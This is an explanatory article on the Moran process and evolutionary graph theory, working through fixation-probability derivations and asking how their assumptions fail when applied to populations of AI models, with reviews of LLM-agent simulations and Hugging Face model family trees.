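# Where Moran-process and evolutionary-graph models break down for AI model populations

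## What do the Moran process and evolutionary graph theory predict, and what do they assume?

The Moran process, introduced by the statistician Patrick Moran in 1958, is a mathematical model of how a new type of individual spreads through a population of fixed size or dies out. Population geneticists use it to compare the effects of selection, in which better reproducers leave more copies, with those of drift, which is change due to chance alone. Evolutionary graph theory, which dates from 2005, adds a network that determines who can replace whom. New versions of AI models also displace their predecessors or vanish, but four facts about them each conflict with an assumption of the mathematics: developers design the versions on purpose, copies cost almost nothing, one model can serve millions of people at once, and companies decide which models spread.

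### One step, and the formula that follows from it

In a Moran process with ten individuals, suppose nine are residents with fitness 1 and one is a variant, a new type, with relative fitness $r = 1.1$, meaning that it reproduces at 1.1 times a resident's rate. Each step has two draws. The first picks a parent with probability proportional to fitness. Total fitness is 10.1, so the variant becomes the parent with probability 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109. The second draw picks one of the other nine individuals, all equally likely, and a copy of the parent replaces it, so the population stays at ten.

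The variant reproduces with probability 0.109, and its copy must replace a resident, so the number of variants rises to two. The number falls to zero if a resident reproduces and its copy replaces the variant, which has probability (9/10.1) × (1/9), or 0.099. In the remaining 79% of steps, one resident replaces another and nothing changes. Chalub (2014), in *Asymptotic expression for the fixation probability of a mutant in star graphs*, also lets a copy replace its own parent, which adds steps in which nothing changes but doesn't affect the results below.

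A step up is therefore 1.1 times as likely as a step down. The useful fact is that this ratio stays the same however far the variant has spread. With $i$ variants in a population of $N$, the two probabilities are

$$\text{up: } \frac{ir}{ir+N-i}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N-1} \qquad \text{down: } \frac{N-i}{ir+N-i}\cdot\frac{i}{N-1}$$

and everything cancels from their ratio except $r$. More variants means more potential parents of that type but fewer residents left to replace, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The odds of a step down against a step up are always $1/r$.

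The fixation probability, the chance that the variant ends up as the whole population, follows from this alone. Write $\rho_i$ for that chance when there are currently $i$ variants. Leaving out the idle steps, the next change is upward with probability $r/(1+r)$ and downward with probability $1/(1+r)$, so

$$\rho_i = \frac{r}{1+r}\,\rho_{i+1} + \frac{1}{1+r}\,\rho_{i-1}, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad \rho_{i+1}-\rho_i = \frac{1}{r}\,(\rho_i-\rho_{i-1}).$$

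In words, each extra copy improves the variant's prospects by $1/r$ times as much as the previous copy did. A variant with no copies has no chance ($\rho_0 = 0$), so the first copy adds $\rho_1$, the next adds $\rho_1/r$, and so on. All $N$ of these gains must add up to 1, because a variant that already fills the population has reached fixation. Summing the geometric series gives

$$\rho_1 = \frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}.$$

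For a neutral variant, with $r = 1$, the gains are all equal and $\rho_1$ is simply $1/N$. A variant that starts from $i$ copies instead of one has the chance $(1-1/r^i)/(1-1/r^N)$. Some values for a single starting copy:

| Relative fitness | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (worse) | 0.059 | 0.000003 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 (better) | 0.148 | 0.091 |

### The same process on a network

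In the Moran process, any individual can replace any other. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) generalises this with evolutionary graphs, networks in which each node holds one individual and the links determine who can replace whom. Each link has a weight, which is the probability that a parent's copy goes along it. In the simplest graphs, a parent is equally likely to replace any of its neighbours. At each step, a parent is chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy then replaces a neighbour. This order is called birth-death updating. The Moran process is the special case of a complete graph, in which every individual neighbours every other.

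The formula above for the fixation probability also holds on any network where every node has the same number of neighbours, such as a ring or a grid whose edges wrap around. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (Galanis, Göbel and colleagues, 2016) gives a short argument. Suppose every node has $d$ neighbours and the total fitness is $W$. The number of variants changes only when a copy crosses a link between a variant and a resident. The variant sends a copy across with probability $r/(dW)$, and the resident sends one the other way with probability $1/(dW)$. This is true of every such link, so however the variants are arranged, their number is $r$ times as likely to rise as to fall. The rest of the derivation is the same as before.

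Lieberman and colleagues state the result more generally, as the isothermal theorem. They define a node's temperature as the sum of the weights on its incoming links, which measures how often neighbours replace its occupant, and show that a graph with equal temperatures everywhere keeps Moran's formula. Their main text adds that only such graphs do, which is too strong if fixation probability is averaged over all starting places, since Galanis and colleagues found a graph with unequal temperatures and the same average probability as Moran's formula. The theorem also doesn't cover how long fixation takes. EvoLudo's *Moran graphs* explains that variants on a ring form one unbroken stretch that can grow only at its two ends, so fixation takes much longer than in an unstructured population even though its probability is the same.

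The star is the standard example of a network that changes the fixation probability. It has one central node and many leaves, and each leaf's only neighbour is the centre. Under birth-death updating, with the first variant equally likely to appear at any node, the fixation probability approaches $1 - 1/r^2$ as the star grows. For $r = 1.1$ that is about 0.174, compared with 0.091 in a large well-mixed population. An exact formula that Chalub reproduces gives 0.182 for a star of ten nodes and 0.170 for one of a hundred.

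The advantage is squared because a variant can spread from one leaf to another only through the centre. The first variant almost always starts on a leaf, where it is unlikely to be replaced soon, because the centre seldom reproduces and its offspring can land on any of the many leaves. Leaves with the variant place copies in the centre at $r$ times the residents' rate, which puts one factor of $r$ into the odds that a variant holds the centre at any moment. A variant in the centre also reproduces at $r$ times a resident's rate, which adds the second factor. The number of variants on the leaves then behaves like an ordinary Moran process with $r^2$ in place of $r$. *Strong Amplifiers of Natural Selection* (Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 10% advantage that works like one of 21%. Squaring also increases a disadvantage. On the ten-node star, a variant with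 $r = 0.9$ has a fixation probability of 0.041, compared with 0.059 in an ordinary Moran process of the same size.

A graph that helps better variants and hinders worse ones is an amplifier of selection, and one that does the reverse is a suppressor. Whether the star is an amplifier depends on the order of events. *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (de Souza and Neves, 2020) reports very different fixation probabilities when an individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the place.

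### Five predictions

Better variants usually die out while they are still rare. As the population grows, a single copy's fixation probability tends to $1 - 1/r$, so ten out of eleven variants with a 10% advantage disappear, as do half of those that reproduce twice as fast as the residents. For a lone copy with $r = 1.1$, the first change in number has a 48% chance of being extinction. In a population of 100, the same variant has a 61% chance of fixation once it reaches ten copies, and 85% at twenty. Early loss does not depend on Moran's one-at-a-time replacement. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wright-Fisher model, which replaces the whole generation at once and gives a slightly better variant about a 37% chance of leaving no copies after one generation.

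A neutral variant reaches fixation with a probability equal to its starting share, which is $i/N$ if it holds $i$ of the $N$ places. This is because the entire population will eventually descend from exactly one of the present individuals, and if fitness plays no part, each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Suppose each birth produces a new neutral variant with a small probability $u$. In one generation, meaning $N$ births, about $Nu$ such variants appear, and a fraction $1/N$ of them eventually take over. Neutral variants therefore replace one another at the rate $u$ per generation, regardless of population size. Geneticists use this steady rate as a "molecular clock" to date evolutionary events.

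Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015), in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, show that the cancellation holds if every site is replaced equally often, or if births and deaths balance at each site. Their version of the star, in which all nodes give birth at the same rate, meets neither condition. With ten nodes, neutral substitutions accumulate at only about 22% of $u$, because nine-tenths of new variants arise at the centre, which is replaced so often that they rarely last.

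With probability 1, the Moran process ends with all residents or all variants, because any mixed population can become uniform and nothing in the process can bring back a lost type. *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs* (2026) notes that these are also the only two end states on any connected graph with two-way links. In this theory, coexistence can be permanent only if the network has at least two "roots", nodes that send out copies but that no other node can replace. If a variant arises at one root, its lineage never dies out but never takes over the whole population. On other networks coexistence is always temporary, though it may last a long time.

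Network structure can greatly change a variant's probability of fixation. Lieberman and colleagues describe a line of individuals in which each can replace only the one to its right. Only the leftmost individual's descendants can fill the line, so a new variant's fixation probability is $1/N$ whatever its fitness. They compare this to a company in which only the chief executive's ideas can prevail. *Amplifiers and Suppressors of Selection for the Moran Process on Undirected Graphs* (Giakkoupis, 2018) shows that networks with two-way links can also produce extreme results. In one family of these networks, any fixed advantage, however slight, makes fixation almost certain as the network grows. In another, a better variant almost certainly dies out as the network grows, however large its fixed advantage.

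Chance has more influence in small populations than in large ones. The better variant's chance of fixation in the table falls from 0.148 to 0.091 as the population grows from ten to a hundred, but a neutral variant's chance falls faster. A 10% advantage therefore multiplies the neutral chance by about 1.5 among ten individuals and by about nine among a hundred. A 1% advantage barely changes the chance of fixation among ten (0.105 against 0.100), but makes fixation ten times as likely among a thousand. Population size matters even more for worse variants. A variant with a 10% handicap has a 6% chance of taking over a population of ten and three chances in a million of taking over a hundred. As a rough rule, drift dominates when the advantage $r - 1$ is much smaller than $1/N$, and selection dominates when it is much larger.

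### The assumptions

Biologists know that these models simplify, and they have reasons for accepting each simplification.

- The population has a fixed size, so every birth comes with exactly one death. A habitat or a tissue often supports a roughly constant number of individuals for as long as a variant takes to spread. In the small intestine of mice, for example, Allen and colleagues model each crypt, a small pit in the lining, as a ring of about five stem cells in which neighbours replace each cell about once in ten days. The assumption is still a real restriction. Allen and McAvoy (2018), in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, who prove results for a much broader class of models, keep it and list it among their limitations. Joshi and colleagues found that if the variant's own spread makes the population grow or shrink, its chance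 of fixation can move far from the standard value.

- Each node holds exactly one individual. This is natural for cells or trees, since one body fills one place.

- Replacements happen one at a time. If individuals reproduce at independent random moments, two births practically never coincide. Galanis and colleagues point out that a continuous-time version of this kind has exactly the same fixation probabilities as the step-by-step one.

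- New variants are rare. Faithful copying is the norm in biology and errors are infrequent, so it is reasonable to follow one variant at a time. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* makes the condition precise: each variant must reach fixation or extinction before the next one appears. The formula also needs this because it covers only two types. With three or more, de Souza and Neves note, exact solutions give way to upper and lower bounds.

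- New variants are undirected. An error in copying DNA does not become more likely because it would be useful, so models such as Allen and McAvoy's can give every birth the same small probability of an error, whatever the current state of the population.

- The first copy of a variant appears at a random place. Biologists accept this for changes that arise spontaneously and could strike anyone. On graphs with equal temperatures it also makes no difference if variants arise at birth instead, according to *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection*. On the star it makes a large one. Variants that arise at birth mostly start at the centre, where the next leaf to reproduce will overwrite them, and Pavlogiannis and colleagues report that the star then stops being an amplifier.

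- Fitness is a fixed property of the type. This is a fair approximation when the environment is stable and a variant's advantage does not depend on who else is around. It is also fairly tolerant about what the advantage consists of: Lieberman and colleagues get the same probabilities if fitter individuals live longer instead of reproducing more often. It fails when success depends on numbers. In one of de Souza and Neves's examples, a game that rewards matching the majority, the variant reproduces at about half the residents' rate while it is rare and at about 1.7 times their rate once it is common. There is no single $r$ to put into the formula, and the calculation needs a separate value for every possible number of variants.

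## What counts as an individual, a birth and a death among AI models?

The Moran process requires a population of countable individuals. For AI models, these could be at least three things, namely the model files that developers publish, the running copies, or the people who use them. A model's share of the population depends on which of these is counted. Suppose a company serves 1,000 customers with one model, which runs on 40 servers with one copy each. The company releases a new version, moves 300 customers to it, starts 20 new servers for it and shuts down ten of the old ones. The new version now accounts for 50% of the company's model files, 40% of its running copies and 30% of its customers.

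The number of births and deaths also depends on what counts as an individual. There has been one birth and no deaths among files, and 20 births and ten deaths among running copies. Among customers there have been 300 of each, because a customer who adopts the new version drops the old one at the same time.

| | (a) Model files | (b) Running copies or agents | (c) Users or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
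| Node | An entry in a repository | A place for one running copy | A user, or a task for which someone uses AI |
| Birth | Someone uploads a new or modified model | Someone starts another copy | A user takes up a model |
| Death | Someone deletes the file | Someone shuts the copy down | The same user drops the previous model |
| Fixation | All files are of one type | All running copies are of one type | Everyone uses the same model |
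| Assumptions that already fail | Fixed size; one death for each birth | Fixed size; one replacement at a time | One replacement at a time; one model per node, if users have several |

Developers share models on websites such as Hugging Face, where uploading a new file doesn't remove an old one, so the number of files keeps growing. Old files stay available after people stop using them, and strict fixation would require someone to delete every file of every other type. "Death" could instead mean that nobody downloads a file any more, but then a dead model can come back, which the Moran process doesn't allow.

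The number of running copies rises and falls with demand, and a company can start thousands at once. A copy's type is also unclear, because copies of one file are identical until someone gives them different instructions, memories or tools, after which they may behave quite differently. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what an AI "self" would be. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six answers from earlier work: the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a single running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage, the character, and the model together with its surrounding system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas, stable characters that a model adopts, help to mark out individual minds. A population model needs only units that people copy and remove, and a rule for telling their types apart, so it can do without a theory of minds. The rule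 can be based on instructions just as well as on weights.

Counting users as the individuals comes closest to the Moran process's fixed population, since each switch is a birth for the new model and a death for the old one. New users join, but the total only has to stay roughly constant while one model displaces another. If people use several models, each task makes a better node than each person. The assumption that individuals are replaced one at a time is harder to defend, because a provider can retire a model and move all of its users in a day.

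### Agents that replace one another

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran a true Moran process on agents whose strategies came from language models. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. For each model and each of three prompt styles, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and had them turned into code.

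Each population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At every step, each agent played a 1,000-round match against every other, using a strategy drawn at random for each match from its attitude's 25. An ordinary Moran update followed, with each agent's total points as its fitness. Each run continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, aggression would take over in 33% of runs that began with four aggressive agents and 67% of runs that began with eight, matching its starting share.

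Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The populations again had twelve agents, and each condition was run 500 separate times, which the paper calls "500 iterations". Each provider's own model translated its strategies into code, so a difference between providers could come from their coding rather than their strategies. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by using a single translator for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

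The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with all agents aggressive, as a range across models and prompts. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Study | Runs per condition | Four of twelve aggressive at the start | Eight of twelve | Four of twelve, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if attitude has no effect | | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Willis and colleagues, two models | 100 | 4–19% | 35–66% | 15–37% |
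| Zúñiga Bolívar, four Western models | 500 | 2–27% | 12–65% | 14–40% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, four Chinese models | 500 | 1–23% | 17–70% | 25–44% |

Without noise, selection usually works against aggressive agents, but it separates cooperative agents from neutral ones much less. In the study of Western models, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, but many of these were near-ties. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plainest prompt, 2% of runs ended aggressive, 49% cooperative and 49% neutral. The cooperative and neutral agents cooperated with each other almost all the time and earned nearly the same, so once selection had removed the aggressive agents, which of the other two took over depended on drift. The near-ties also make the count sensitive to small changes. When Zúñiga Bolívar retranslated about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies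 with a different model, the most common outcome changed in five of twelve combinations, each time between cooperative and neutral.

Fitness in these simulations depends on who else is present, so there is no single relative fitness $r$. The first of the three studies reports payoffs from which $r$ can be worked out for every number of aggressive agents. For ChatGPT-4o with the plainest prompt, a lone aggressive agent earns about 0.76 times as much as the others. With eight aggressive agents the two sides earn the same, and with eleven an aggressive agent earns 1.19 times as much as the one that remains. The earlier derivation needs only a small change. If $r_j$ is the relative fitness when there are $j$ aggressive agents, each extra agent improves the prospects of aggression by $1/r_j$ times as much as the previous one did, which gives

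$$\rho_i = \frac{1+\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k} 1/r_j}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k} 1/r_j}.$$

When cooperative and neutral agents are grouped together, the formula gives aggression a 21% chance of taking over the population if it starts with four agents and a 61% chance if it starts with eight. Willis and colleagues observed 14% and 66%, which is within the chance error for 100 runs. The simulation therefore behaves as the theory predicts, and the language models' role is to supply the payoffs.

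With the same payoffs, results for twelve agents don't carry over to large markets. In a large population, aggression breaks even only when about 76% of agents are aggressive. If two-thirds of agents start out aggressive, aggression has a 61% chance of taking over in a population of twelve, because a few lucky steps can carry it past the break-even point. In a population of a thousand, the chance is only about 2%.

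All three studies treat running agents as the individuals and attitudes as the types. They can show whether aggression would spread among agents built on a given model, and that this differs between models. With the plainest prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 2% for each of the other three Western models. No population contained agents from more than one model, so the studies cannot show whether one company's model would displace another's. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves such mixed populations to future work.

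*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) also used running agents but added a source of new variants. Its market had 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. This is death-birth updating, with the population size fixed by design. In one version of the market, agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. In a control version without payments, the program removed two random agents per round and chose parents at random.

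After 25 rounds of the market that charged for tokens, all 20 agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. This never happened in the control, where an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. Both versions had about 48 replacements per run, so selection explains the difference rather than turnover. The control result is close to that expected from a neutral Moran process of this size, which should keep about six founding lineages after 48 replacements. Drift alone would need about 360 replacements on average to leave only one.

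A single line of descent reached fixation here, but not a single type. Every birth produced a rewritten prompt, so new variants were never rare, and the final agents shared an ancestor without being identical. The trait that spread was also one that customers would not want. In the market that charged for tokens, the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10% because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones, although nothing in the rules rewarded mistakes. The experiment shows that competition can change agents that don't know the rules and receive no feedback. The speed of that change is weak evidence about real markets, where an operator with a profitable agent could start more copies immediately instead of waiting for a competitor's place to fall vacant.

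### Users who copy one another

When the individuals are users, models spread because people switch to them. The Moran process then becomes a model of imitation. Suppose a random user compares results with another random user and may adopt that person's model. Under a common assumption called the Fermi rule, the probability of copying is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{peer}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

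where $\pi$ stands for each user's payoff and $\beta$ for how strongly people respond to a difference. At $\beta = 0$ they copy half the time whatever the payoffs. At large $\beta$ they nearly always copy someone who does better and almost never someone who does worse.

If a new model gives its users a payoff higher by $\Delta$, and $i$ of $N$ people use it, the probabilities that it gains or loses a user are

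$$\text{up: } \frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{i}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} \qquad \text{down: } \frac{i}{N}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

A gain and a loss both require a meeting between a user of the new model and a user of the old one, so the probability of such a meeting cancels from their ratio. A gain is therefore $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely as a loss, however many people have switched, and Moran's formula for the fixation probability still holds with $r = e^{\beta\Delta}$.

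Here, though, $r$ depends partly on the users, such as how well they can judge quality, while the formula treats it as a property of the variant alone. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, relative fitness is about 1.11, and a model with one user has a 10% chance of taking over a large population. If people respond four times as strongly to the same difference, relative fitness is 1.49 and the chance is 33%, even though the model is no better than before.

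This use of the Moran process is already common in research on human behaviour. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (2026) uses it for people on an online platform who imitate others in their group. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), only the human players imitate one another, and the AI agents never change their behaviour. Imitation involves a choice, but as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out, the Moran process has no decision step, since offspring cannot choose their parents. The paper also points out that a strategy that works well for one player may not work for another. A novelist who copies a programmer's choice of model, for example, may end up worse off. Imitation also spreads only models that somebody already uses, whereas a real user can read a review and pick a model that no acquaintance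 has tried.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct application to the choice of AI models, a simulation of 512 users. Each user has an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and tells it to act either selfishly or for the collective good, which makes six types. In each generation, the assistants play one of three games in random groups of four or of 64: contributing to a public good, averting a shared disaster, or harvesting a resource that can run out. Every user then compares payoffs with one random peer and copies that peer's model and instruction with a probability given by the Fermi rule with $\beta = 1$. The model and the instruction then each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000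 generations per run.

The table gives each model's average share of users over the last 100 generations, with both instructions added together.

| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Shared disaster | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% |
| Common resource | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Public good | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Shared disaster | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% |
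| Common resource | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% |

No model reached fixation. The shares settled and then fluctuated around a typical mix. Individual runs were mixed, so the averages don't come from combining runs with different winners. If one type had taken over nearly the whole population in each run, the standard errors for the more common types would be four or five percentage points, but Willis and colleagues report one or two.

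The simulation is weak evidence that several models would coexist in a real market, because its random changes rule out permanent fixation. They produce about 2.6 new choices per generation among 512 users, so a model that loses all its users soon gets one back. New variants also arrive far too often for the Moran formula, since a neutral type would need something like a thousand generations to take over. Each variant is a user trying one of three products that exist from the beginning, rather than a new model.

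Chance also plays a large part in this simulation. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and at $\beta = 1$ a user with the best possible result still has a 27% chance of copying a peer with the worst. Real users are probably less likely to switch, and the study leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. The researchers say their results show where imitation tends to lead, not how fast or how far a real market would go. The results do establish that the winner depends on the setting, since the same three models finish in a different order when the game or the group size changes. A model can also win users while making everyone worse off. In the public-good game with groups of 64, selfish GPT assistants held 65% of users on average, but total welfare was only 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

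A large population can take a long time to reach fixation, even if lost types can't return. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) applies a Moran process to a queueing system, with 10,000 individuals initially split evenly between two strategies. In ten runs of 50,000 steps, neither strategy took over, and the shares stayed near a stable mix. But 50,000 steps are only five generations for a population of that size, and without new variants one strategy must eventually take over. For a product with millions of users, fixation may be too far off to matter, and predicting the shares before then is more useful.

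### Lineages as the individuals

A trained model can also count as one member of a family, together with the models that developers derive from it. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proposes such lineages as the units that evolve. On this view, the training of a single model corresponds to an organism's development, and the evolutionary step comes when developers fine-tune a finished model (train it further for some purpose), distil it (train another model to imitate it) or use it as the starting point for the next generation. Lineages form a Darwinian population, according to Dalla Riva, if four conditions hold over some period:

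- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training data or training methods.
- Inherited changes make lineages differ in their "encodings", meaning which states of the world a model's predictions can tell apart.
- The better a lineage performs in deployment, the more likely developers are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- Performance in deployment means that of the whole model over the relevant range of tasks.

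Researchers disagree about whether meeting such conditions amounts to natural selection. These four only make a population qualify, and the equations of population genetics need five more. Each lineage must keep its encoding fixed while in use. Its fitness must depend only on its performance, not on which other lineages are present. Developers must choose parents with probability proportional to fitness, as in the Moran process. Descendants must inherit the parent's encoding, apart from changes that occur with set probabilities. The population's future changes must depend only on its present state, not on its history. If these conditions also hold, the lineages follow the generation-by-generation Wright-Fisher model.

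The proposal defines birth more clearly than a file count does, because it separates models that others build on from those that merely sit in a repository. Its account of death is weaker. Developers can abandon a lineage, but none of the nine conditions requires one lineage to end when another begins, whereas the Wright-Fisher model normally assumes a constant population size. Inheritance is also messier than in biology. Dalla Riva acknowledges that techniques spread between laboratories, so a model can take its weights from one lineage and its training method from another.

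Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small language models trained on computer code. The heritable trait was the share of training text that contained brackets, and fitness was how well a model could distinguish correctly bracketed code from scrambled code. Over 25 generations of selection, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. A program enforced the rule for choosing parents, whereas managers in a company decide which model to build on and may weigh cost or strategy as well as performance. Dalla Riva therefore considers the conditions more plausible for laboratory populations than for commercial markets. In this account, the approach breaks down if the tasks change quickly, if engineers change what counts as success, or if a lineage's fitness depends strongly on its competitors.

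## What changes when developers design new variants on purpose?

The Moran formula gives the chance that a variant takes over once it exists. The pace of change in a population also depends on how often variants appear, and the standard approach multiplies the two:

$$\text{takeovers per generation} = \underbrace{Nu}_{\text{arrival}} \times \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{spread}}$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $u$ is the probability that a birth produces a given kind of variant, and $\rho$ is that variant's fixation probability. Suppose one birth in a million produces a variant with a 10% advantage. In a population of 1,000, such a variant appears every 1,000 generations on average and has a one-in-eleven chance of taking over, so a takeover happens about every 11,000 generations.

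McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, call these "origin-fixation" models and trace them to 1969, some forty years after the first formulas for fixation probability. The models have a consequence that leading biologists of the mid-20th century rejected: the supply of variants can steer evolution even when selection decides every takeover. Suppose two kinds of improvement arise at rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ and have small advantages $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $s = r - 1$. The odds that the first kind takes over next, rather than the second, are

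$$\frac{u_1}{u_2}\times\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If developers improve coding three times as often as translation, and both improvements bring the same advantage, the next takeover is three times as likely to come from coding as from translation. Even if translation improvements bring twice the advantage, the next takeover is still 1.5 times as likely to come from coding.

Multiplying arrival by spread works only if variants are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives, since the fixation formula covers only two types. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) puts the condition into numbers by comparing two times. The average wait between successful variants is $1/(Nu\rho)$ generations, and a successful variant needs about $2\ln N/s$ generations to spread. Because $\rho$ is roughly proportional to $s$, the size of the advantage cancels from the comparison,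 which leaves the condition

$$N u \ln N \ll 1.$$

In the example above, the left side is 0.007, so the condition holds, and the roughly 140 generations of spreading hardly matter next to the 11,000 generations of waiting. *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time* defines the effective rate of evolution as $1/(t_1+t_2)$, where $t_1$ is the wait and $t_2$ is the time to spread. A larger supply of variants can shorten the wait, but it cannot raise this rate above $1/t_2$.

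### How design changes the arrival of variants

In the Moran process, a larger population has more births and therefore more variants. Developers create variants by starting projects, so the supply depends on their budgets and ideas, and a popular model doesn't automatically produce more variants than an unpopular one. Suppose developers release $A$ variants per generation regardless of the number of users, $N$, and each variant starts with one user. A neutral variant has a $1/N$ chance of taking over, so takeovers happen at the rate $A/N$. This rate falls as the number of users grows, so the steady "molecular clock" of biology disappears. For variants with relative fitness $r>1$, the rate in a large population is $A(1-1/r)$, which doesn't depend on population size, whereas in biology it grows in proportion to $N$.

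Developers also choose what to change, when to release it, and at which node to launch it. The timing of releases makes the rarity condition very hard to meet. Suppose a million users each reconsider their choice of model once a month, and a new model has a 10% advantage. By the formula for spreading time, the model needs about 290 months, or 24 years, to spread from its first user to its last. Spreading from a tenth of users to nine-tenths alone takes 46 months. Large developers release new models every few months, so several later models would arrive before the first had finished spreading.

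Biologists call this overlap clonal interference. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* describes how it affects the speed of evolution. While variants are rare, doubling their supply doubles the speed. Once they compete, speed grows only about as fast as the logarithm of population size, so going from a hundred million individuals to a billion raises the speed by roughly an eighth. Competition also filters out small improvements, because a larger one often arrives while they are still spreading.

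Frequent new variants also undermine the results about networks. *Evolutionary graph theory derived from eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2020) followed a variant with twice the residents' birth rate on networks of four sites, while residents could also produce a second variant with three times their birth rate. The more often the second variant arose, the lower the first one's fixation probability became on every network. The drop was smallest on the complete graph, because variants spread fastest there. A ring and a complete graph gave equal fixation probabilities, as the isothermal theorem requires, only when no second variant could appear. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* adds that the assumption of rare variants probably fails sooner on amplifiers, the networks meant to help advantageous variants most, than on the complete graph, because fixation takes longer on them.

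Deliberate design also weakens the influence that the supply of new variants has on which ones spread. McCandlish and Stoltzfus note that when two useful variants are present together, selection can favor the better one directly, so it matters less which kind arises more often.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the best evidence that new AI models differ from their parents in consistent directions. The researchers collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Each record has structured tags, such as the model's licence and task, and about two-thirds of the models also have a documentation page called a model card. Many tags name the model that a developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations.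 Of its 18 children, 13 are quantizations (compressed copies) and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

To compare relatives, the researchers kept only fine-tuned models and measured how much the terms in their tags overlap, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family are much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent are, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Other similarity measures, including some based on the model cards, show the same general pattern.

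Random copying errors would produce the reverse. Suppose a parent has 20 traits and each of two children differs from it in three, chosen at random. The children differ from each other in five or six traits, because their changes seldom overlap. If they instead share two changes and each has one of its own, each still differs from the parent in three traits, but they differ from each other in only two. More generally, if each child has $m$ changes and $c$ of them are shared, the siblings differ in $2(m-c)$ traits, which is less than $m$ only if they share more than half their changes.

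Laufer and colleagues also studied single traits, and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances from parent to child. That rate is very high by biological standards. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* often assumes one useful change per million births in its simulations. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the ranking, and 84% did. They would expect only about half of random changes to fit an ordering. Fitting the ranking to the same data raises that baseline somewhat, but for 132 of the 140 pairs of licences, most changes also ran in the ranked direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

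Licences generally moved from companies' own restrictive terms, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, towards more open ones such as Apache 2.0. This surprised the researchers, because Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the same agreement. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal trouble.

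A model's task changed in 23% of inheritances, and 95% of these changes fit a single ordering. The ordering runs from basic tasks such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Derived models also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, most often only English, and their model cards are about half as long.

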